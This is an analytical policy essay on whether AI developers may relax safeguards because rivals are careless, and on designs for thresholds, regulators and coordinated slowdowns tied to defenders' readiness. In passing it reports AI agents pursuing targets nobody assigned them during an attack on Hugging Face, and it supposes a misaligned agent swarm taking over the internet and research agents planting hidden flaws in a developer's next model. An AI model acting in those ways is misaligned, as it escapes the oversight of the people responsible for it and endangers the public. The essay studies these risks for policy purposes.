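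The August report also has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company, as did the February report. The February section described the company's strategy, which included prioritizing especially beneficial uses of its models. Every Risk Report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, so a list of benefits doesn't by itself mean that Anthropic is using the marginal-risk argument.

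Examples make it easier to judge Anthropic's claim that it does good by staying at the frontier. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) credits Claude with helping defenders find more than 33,000 serious software flaws. It also says Claude helped the World Health Organization's Africa office produce its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, which had taken up to a full day.

A company a few months behind the leader could probably have helped with the Ebola report just as well. A lead matters more for finding software flaws before attackers do, because defenders gain most from a model that attackers can't yet match. A benefits analysis should therefore count what would be lost if Anthropic moved more slowly, which may be much less than everything people do with Claude. Even the benefit of finding software flaws is smaller than you would expect from the number found, because maintainers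 have been slow to fix them.

The argument will matter more in the next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, now that Anthropic has declared its automated-research threshold met. If Anthropic is the first to reach a dangerous capability, it can't yet cite anyone else's models, so its marginal risk is its absolute risk. If Anthropic did not meet its own industry-wide recommendations at least while it was in the lead, thezvi, citing the forecaster Peter Wildeford, would take that as a sign that voluntary self-governance had largely failed.

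### What a developer would need to know

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI paper on the use of marginal risk (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks explicitly or implicitly compared their models' risks with those of competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy examined in the paper, but a developer that wants to relax its safeguards because a rival is careless still faces the problems the paper describes.

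A developer that wants to relax its safeguards because a rival is less careful first has to show that the rival's model has crossed the same capability threshold. Developers struggle to establish this even for their own models. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. A rival's published scores may come from different tests or overstate what its model can do. Companies can test one another's released models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but a company may never release a model that accelerates research.

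The developer must then show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Outsiders can't observe some safeguards, and companies keep others secret for good reasons. A company that doesn't describe how it monitors its research agents may have an excellent system or none at all. Williams and colleagues also warn that companies may be biased towards overrating their own safeguards and underrating everyone else's.

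Mistakes become likely when a developer has many rivals to judge. Suppose it has four careful rivals and a 10% chance of wrongly judging any one of them careless. If the mistakes are independent, it has a 34% chance of misjudging at least one, and one is enough to invoke OpenAI's clause. If all five developers judge one another, they make 20 such judgements, and the chance of at least one mistake is 88%. Developers could then start relaxing their safeguards even though none of them had been careless.

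Finally, the developer has to show that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't add meaningfully to the total risk. For misuse, Williams and colleagues give three conditions:

- Attackers know about the rival's less protected model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing by using both models together.

They think the last condition is unlikely to hold. An attacker might use an unrestricted model to write malicious code and a stronger, better-protected one to plan how to enter a network. Each company could truthfully say that its model alone wasn't enough for the attack, although the two together were.

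Meta's February 2025 framework raises a similar problem. Under it, a model met the critical threshold only if a catastrophe wouldn't occur without "this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, the danger would be new, but neither model would meet the threshold because an attacker could use the other.

Other industries often compare risks, but Williams and colleagues find that they usually do so differently. European transport regulators apply the principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. An airline couldn't expect a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people.

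### Five developers, each citing the others

Imagine five careful developers, each with a 1% chance of a catastrophic failure over some period. The failures are independent, and the numbers are invented. One developer becomes careless, and its risk rises to 5%. The others then relax their safeguards one at a time, each pointing out that the world was already dangerous. These are the chances of at least one failure at each stage.

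| Developers at 5% | Chance of at least one failure | Added by the latest to relax |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | |
| One | 8.7% | 3.8 points |
| Two | 12.4% | 3.7 points |
| Three | 16.0% | 3.5 points |
| Four | 19.4% | 3.4 points |
| Five | 22.6% | 3.3 points |

The last developer to relax its safeguards adds almost as much danger as the first. All four of its rivals are already careless by then, but that reduces the danger it adds by only about 15%. So for independent accidents, the claim that one developer's restraint makes little difference is mostly wrong. Williams and colleagues make the same point about losing control of a model, where a second risky model could double the chance of a disaster. They add that escaped models might exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse.

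Misuse can work differently. Suppose one attacker always picks the least protected model. His chance of causing a catastrophe is 1% while all five developers are careful and 5% once one of them relaxes. The other four add no risk if they relax too, so the marginal-risk argument is correct for each of them.

Yet together they may be making a serious mistake. Once all five have relaxed, no single developer can reduce the risk by becoming careful again, because the attacker will use another model. The risk returns to 1% only if all five restore their safeguards. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. No mine could have saved him by protecting him better on its own, but some courts would still hold each one liable.

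OpenAI's rule that it must stay more careful than the offending rival slows this decline but may not stop it. In the example with independent accidents, four developers could each settle at a 4.9% chance of failure while the careless one stayed at 5%, and the chance of at least one failure would still be 22.3%. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully offers more protection, since an increase of three percentage points in the chance of catastrophe is surely meaningful.

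A gradual decline is harder to prevent. If each of the five developers moved from 1% to 5% in ten steps, each step would add less than 0.4 percentage points to the total. After all fifty steps, the total would have risen from 4.9% to 22.6%. Someone has to add up the increases, but none of the five developers is responsible for doing so. Williams and colleagues call this gradual rise the "boiling frog" effect and think it especially plausible when no regulator is watching the total.

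### When the developer sets the pace

So far, each developer has assumed it can't affect the risk from its rivals. That is reasonable for a small company deciding whether to filter requests about old software flaws, but much less so for a leading developer deciding whether to let AI speed up its research.

A leader that moves faster can make its rivals move faster too. They may learn from its products that a method works, train on its models' answers, or shorten their own safety tests because they fear losing customers. In August, while OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra, an outside commentator told Axios that Anthropic would most likely reach artificial general intelligence first if it alone did not commit to an internal pause. Even if the prediction was wrong, a rival that believed it would have had a reason to cut its own pause short, and each company could then have blamed the other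 for its decision to keep going.

In the earlier example, the leader has a 1% risk of failure and each of its four rivals has a 5% risk. If the leader speeds up and doubles its own risk to 2%, but the rivals don't react, the chance of at least one failure rises from 19.4% to 20.2%, which is less than one percentage point. But if each rival rushes to keep up and its risk rises from 5% to 6%, the chance rises to 23.5%. The speedup then adds about four points, five times what the leader would estimate if it assumed its rivals' behaviour was fixed.

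These reactions are hard to measure, and a company that wants to go faster has an incentive to assume they are small. Anthropic's policy requires it to compare competitors' capabilities and safeguards with its own, including those of its future models. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the policy doesn't explicitly require Anthropic to consider how competitors would respond if it slowed down.

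The best reply is that the rivals would speed up anyway. They have similar tools, investors who want results, and many of the same published methods. If their pace doesn't depend on the leader's, a careful leader can help by reaching new capabilities first and warning people. In the earlier timetable, defenders were ready in time when the leader alone doubled its pace and warned them immediately.

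This is a serious argument for speed, and it holds even if rivals speed up somewhat in response. Defenders who start at month 6 are ready at month 15, so they are exposed for less than the original five months as long as rivals reach the capability after month 10. If the leader's progress brings rivals there before month 10, its speed has made defenders worse off.

Governments may not benefit from the early warning in the same way. Suppose a legislature can't pass the necessary law before month 20, whatever evidence anyone presents. If rivals arrive at month 10 instead of month 16, as originally scheduled, the law will be ten months late rather than four. For institutions that can't act sooner, each month by which the leader speeds up its rivals adds a month to the delay.

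Another good reply is that a developer can use the time it saves to make its rivals safer. Suppose the leader lets its own risk rise from 1% to 2% and moves the freed staff to a safety technique that cuts each rival's risk from 5% to 3%. The chance of at least one failure falls from 19.4% to 13.2%. A rule against ever relaxing safeguards would forbid this improvement. But the benefit comes entirely from the technique, so the leader would need to show that the technique worked and that rivals had adopted it. If the staff built the next model instead, the argument would no longer apply.

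### Where the argument holds

The clearest case is the security of a model's weights. In September 2025, Google DeepMind allowed for weaker security when a model's capabilities didn't differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker protection. A thief gains little by stealing a model that is no better than one he can download. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice also seems to let developers make comparisons with open models when deciding on security, but its position on other safeguards is less clear.

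The argument is also fairly good for relaxing blocks on requests about a skill that attackers can already get elsewhere. If a downloadable model can find a common type of website flaw for a dollar or two, a company that refuses to discuss that flaw mostly inconveniences people trying to fix it. The company should still check that its own model isn't easier to use, and that combining the two models doesn't make a worse attack possible.

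The argument that others are less careful fails for a leader whose models can do things that no one else's can, because there is no existing danger to compare them with. It is also weak for sabotage by a developer's own research agents, even if every rival is careless. A hidden flaw that these agents plant in the developer's next model is an additional danger, and a rival's failure to monitor its own agents does not make that flaw less likely.

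## Could a threshold be tied to the readiness of the whole ecosystem?

A developer may have to plan around careless rivals, even if they are a poor excuse for weaker safeguards, because they shorten the time defenders have to prepare. An acceleration threshold could account for this in at least four ways, shown in the table. The first two designs are invented for this comparison, and the other two resemble proposals that Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI published in 2026.

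| Design | What someone measures | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening threshold | The developer's research pace, plus a few signs of how ready outsiders are | The developer | Stronger safeguards at a smaller speedup |
| Readiness gap | Preparation time and diffusion lag for each dangerous capability | The developer, using figures from outside bodies | Early access for defenders, and no wide release until the gap closes |
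| Common regulator | Every frontier developer's risks and safeguards | A government agency, drawing on independent evaluators | Permission to continue, fines or a ban |
| Agreed slowdown | Time between models, or capability on a shared scale | Developers together, or a legislature | Everyone waits |

### A threshold that tightens when outsiders are unready

One of Anthropic's two tests is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, regardless of how well defenders are doing. The company could instead lower that threshold to 1.5 times the old pace whenever open-source maintainers had fixed fewer than half of the severe flaws it had reported to them. In Anthropic's May count, maintainers had fixed 75 of 530, or 14%, so the lower threshold would have applied, though many of those reports were too recent for the figure to mean much.

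If the pace rose by a tenth of its old level each month, it would reach 1.5 times that level after five months and twice that level after ten, so the tighter rule would give five more months of warning. But if one new model pushed the pace from 1.4 to 2.1 times the old level, the tighter rule would give no extra warning, because the pace would pass both thresholds at once.

A company could adopt this rule alone, without waiting for a law. Anthropic already promises more caution when its competitors are careful. This rule would reverse that logic by committing the company to more caution when outsiders are struggling.

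But the developer would choose the indicators and could influence them. Anthropic could raise the share of fixed flaws by reporting only the ones that are easy to fix. The extra safeguards might also do little for the people who are unready, since moving a model to a better-protected cluster doesn't repair a hospital's software. The rule would have to require something outsiders can use, such as earlier warnings or money for repairs.

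### Comparing preparation time with the lag

A more direct design ignores research speed and compares how long defenders need with how long they have. Research speed still affects the result, because the lag shrinks when every developer speeds up. If they all move at s times their old pace, a lag of L months becomes L ÷ s. Defenders who need P months are ready in time only if L ÷ s is at least P, so

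greatest speedup defenders can absorb = L ÷ P

If the lag is 12 months and defenders need nine to prepare, they can keep up with research at up to 1.33 times its present pace, so a threshold set at a doubling would come too late. With the four-month lag in the earlier timetable, that limit falls to 0.44 times the present pace, and defenders would be unready even if research didn't speed up. AI that doubled the defenders' speed would double the limit.

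Government institutes already measure the lag for cyberattacks, but they learn how long a capability took to spread only after it has spread. Preparation time is even harder to measure, because nobody has agreed when a country's hospitals count as ready. Suppose the lag is four to seven months and preparation takes five to nine. Defenders could be ready anywhere from two months early to five months late, so the rule would have to specify who gets the benefit of the doubt.

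Reaching the trigger shouldn't automatically mean a pause. If rivals are developing the capability independently, a pause by the leader won't delay them. The leader can help more by giving defenders early access and making its model harder to copy.

Governments could shorten preparation time too. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic proposes funding national cybersecurity agencies to handle 10 to 100 times as many flaw reports as they do now, each in under seven days. It also proposes a reserve of control hardware so power and water companies could replace equipment after a destructive attack. It warns that the most important investments of this kind take years and that nobody can make them during a crisis.

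Anthropic admits that plans for making society more resilient to automated research are less mature than those for biology and cyberattacks. A readiness-gap rule could therefore cover particular dangers that faster research brings sooner, but nobody yet knows what it would mean for a government to be "ready" for the speedup as a whole.

### A regulator that decides for every developer

Under the June framework, a government agency could act against a developer on any of four grounds:

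- The developer has not completed and published the required documents.
- Its outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards running.

The agency could fine the developer, bar it from deploying further models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic also offers legislators several ways to limit the agency. For example, legislators could require the agency to sue instead of imposing penalties itself, or to rely on the developer's or evaluator's findings about risk instead of its own view.

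The framework's other half covers strengthening society's defences, but Anthropic doesn't connect the two halves. The agency's powers would be the same whether hospitals had repaired all their software or none of it. An evaluator could connect them by counting weak defences as a reason a model might cause a catastrophe. Automated research also counts as a covered risk only where it could worsen biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, which leaves out the risk of one country suddenly overtaking another.

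In November, Amodei suggested legislation that goes further. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds that the government could block training and internal use as well as release. Covering internal use matters for an acceleration threshold because a model can speed up research without being released.

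In an essay reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody, evaluators included, can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be. They fear that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval." This seems a strong objection to approving models one at a time, but it is weaker against requirements that an inspector can check directly, such as logging what a company's research agents do.

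The other doubt is whether Anthropic wants such a law. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI points out that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted is an industry draft from October. That draft would override some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe is imminent. Amodei now says that any federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that lobbying for his proposals will be one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws, though he says he hopes he is wrong. Once somebody drafts a bill based on the essay, the company's response to it will be better evidence than what either man says now.

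### An agreed slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in September for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that during the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had pursued targets nobody had assigned them. He worried that within six to twelve months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

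His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, as some banks do with resident supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He called this "pacing the frontier", a phrase he linked to a July open letter of that name, and said it did not mean halting training.

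OpenAI had already stopped some of its own work. Axios reported that in August the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models it was preparing for use. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources to safety. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) recounts that in September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI says this pause had a "real competitive cost".

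Both pauses gave OpenAI time to improve its own safeguards, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, without making either pause depend on whether defenders or governments were ready. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though consensus looked difficult.

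By 30 November both companies had more specific ideas. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* describes Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a new frontier model couldn't help improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic exempts safety work, and that a qualified agency could extend the wait under Amodei's proposed law.

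A waiting period limits how many times a year one model can help build the next. Even if AI cut all other development time to nothing, a 90-day wait would allow about four rounds a year and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26. A 90-day wait would have kept Model 2, which finished training in July, out of capability research until around October.

But the limit doesn't restrict how much better each model can be than the last, and older models can keep working while the new one waits. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today." He has a point, since four very large improvements a year could easily exceed the present pace.

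OpenAI proposes limits on capability instead. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold on a common scale, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor the models. The scale would rely partly on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Companies could compare scores if they all used the same text, but the scores would not measure how dangerous a model is or whether anyone can defend against it.

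One part of OpenAI's proposal does concern people outside the laboratory. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company wants to limit how far AI surpasses human abilities, and to adjust the limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A government could similarly let its agency extend the 60- or 90-day waiting period while defenders were behind. Otherwise, the period would stay the same however much time defenders needed.

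No agreement exists yet for a company to break. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei in September, but that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly. Freedom Bunker counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

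### Answering for people you don't control

A developer can't make a hospital install repairs or a parliament pass a law, but it can decide whether to proceed when they aren't ready, just as a ship's captain who can't control the weather can decide whether to leave port. A developer might cite this lack of control as an objection, and it is a good reason not to blame the developer for other people's failures. It is still reasonable to ask the developer to take those failures into account, especially when it can reduce them by warning people sooner.

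A more worrying problem is that the least prepared party might get a veto. A rival government could delay its own preparations to keep an American company waiting. Even if everyone acted in good faith, requiring all of them to be ready would almost certainly fail. Suppose 200 organizations each have an independent 95% chance of being ready by a deadline. The chance that all of them are ready is about 1 in 28,500, but the chance that at least 90% are ready is over 99%.

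A rule could therefore require only a share of organizations to be ready, such as 90%, or only those whose failure would hurt the most people. This removes the veto, but attackers can look for the remaining 10%, so whoever writes the rule is also choosing whom to leave exposed. That choice is uncomfortable, but developers already make it whenever they release a model without checking who is ready.

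The condition might also never be met. New flaws keep appearing, and biological defences may always take longer than the lag. If development had to halt completely until the condition was met, the threshold would then amount to a permanent ban. Some people want one, including Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who have introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

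For anyone who wants development to continue, the obvious remedy is a milder consequence and a fixed review date. A developer could have to provide early access and delay wide release for six months. An outside body would then decide whether more waiting would help. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models are worth studying, and he thinks another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A delay should therefore come with a list of what people will do during it, so that the reviewers can check whether they did it.

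### Rivals, China and competition law

A developer that waits may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run, from November to January, would use up about a third of a four-month lead, which is why Amodei called it "very substantial." The actual loss is probably smaller. UA.News reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay and will make up for part of it. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others.

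A law that bound every American developer would protect a careful company from its American rivals, but not from Chinese ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to slow down only as far as the American lead allows, and to protect that lead with chip restrictions and measures against theft and distillation. thezvi thinks the lead is already long enough for reasonable precautions. The disagreement matters less for a 90-day wait than for an open-ended one. If Chinese models are six to twelve months behind, one 90-day wait fits inside the lead, but repeating it before every new model might not.

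A voluntary slowdown could also violate competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually hurt customers. Five AI companies that agreed to delay their next models could look like a cartel, whatever their reasons. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

Anthropic's June framework wouldn't solve this. It proposes legal protection so that companies can share information about attackers, methods of vetting users and defences against distillation, but no exemption for agreements about pace. The simplest solution is a law that imposes the same wait on everybody, because companies then wouldn't need to agree with one another. A company can also slow down alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, but it bears the loss itself.

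### Who gets to use the strongest models?

Slowing releases without slowing research would make a few companies more powerful. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's view that research is unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The gap between what laboratories and everyone else can do would then widen every month. Limits on internal use would avoid some of this, as would giving evaluators the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised them.

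People who favour open-weight models can argue that defenders can't prepare with a model they aren't allowed to use, which is a stronger argument than "information should be free". The volunteers who maintain important software may fail a vetting process or live in a country where access isn't allowed. Defenders who have access can also lose it. In June, an export-control order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 for every customer at once. Nobody could have switched off a downloaded model that a hospital was running on its own machines.

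In the timing model, nine months of preparation and a four-month lag leave defenders exposed for five months. If the leader published the weights on the first day, attackers would have them immediately, and defenders would be exposed until they finished preparing. Publication would therefore reduce exposure only if it cut preparation time from nine months to less than five. Thousands of programmers working on shared software might manage this. It is very hard to believe for vaccines, and nobody can take the weights back if the guess is wrong.

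Opponents of a slowdown also distrust the people who would run it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that Amodei writes for pages about making AI trustworthy but never discusses how to make the officials who could switch it off trustworthy. He adds that big companies can afford the lawyers and would end up writing the rules. HotAir, a conservative commentary site, claims that many of the likely auditors have financial or personal ties to Anthropic.

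The June framework has reasonable answers to some of this, including court review, a ban on evaluators with a financial interest in the developer, and random assignment of highly rated evaluators. A company that can't choose its evaluator has less opportunity to reward a friendly one. These protections would need to be in the law, because a company that only recommends them can drop them.

Delay can also harm people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If faster AI research would bring cures sooner, slowing it would mean more deaths from disease, whether or not it prevented a catastrophe. A catastrophe could kill far more people, so this doesn't rule out a slowdown, but it is a good reason to limit the most dangerous capabilities before limiting everything.

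### One developer under all four designs

A hypothetical developer has excellent safeguards, and AI has doubled its research speed. It will reach a dangerous capability at month 6, and its less careful rivals will reach it at month 10. Defenders need nine months to prepare after someone first shows them the capability, and software maintainers are far behind on repairs.

| Design | Verdict | Reason |
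|---|---|---|
| Tightening threshold | Act, and it should have acted already | The pace passed 1.5 before it reached 2 |
| Readiness gap | Act, whatever the research speed | Defenders need nine months and have four |
| Common regulator | The developer may continue, but its rivals may not | Only the rivals' safeguards are inadequate |
| Agreed slowdown | Wait along with everyone else | Good safeguards earn no exemption |

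If nobody slows down, defenders are ready at month 15, after five months of exposure. If an agreed slowdown halves everyone's pace, the developer reaches the capability at month 12, its rivals reach it at month 20, and defenders are ready at month 21, after one month of exposure.

If the careful developer slows down alone, its rivals reach the capability first, at month 10. Even if they tell defenders immediately, defenders aren't ready until month 19 and are exposed for nine months. So a tightening threshold could make matters worse if the developer responded by halving its pace. The developer would do better to keep its pace and show defenders the capability at month 6.

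The regulator could do better than any of these by holding the rivals back for five months while they improved their safeguards. The rivals would then reach the capability at month 15, just as defenders became ready, and the careful developer wouldn't have to slow down. But this works only if the regulator can hold back every rival. One foreign company that published its weights at month 10 would bring back the five months of exposure.

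If defenders need only three months, the readiness-gap rule would let the developer continue at double speed, since defenders would be ready a month before the rivals arrived. The agreed slowdown would still hold everyone back. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether anyone else needs time. A government worried about the balance of power might still want the slowdown, and the readiness-gap rule doesn't account for the time that government needs.
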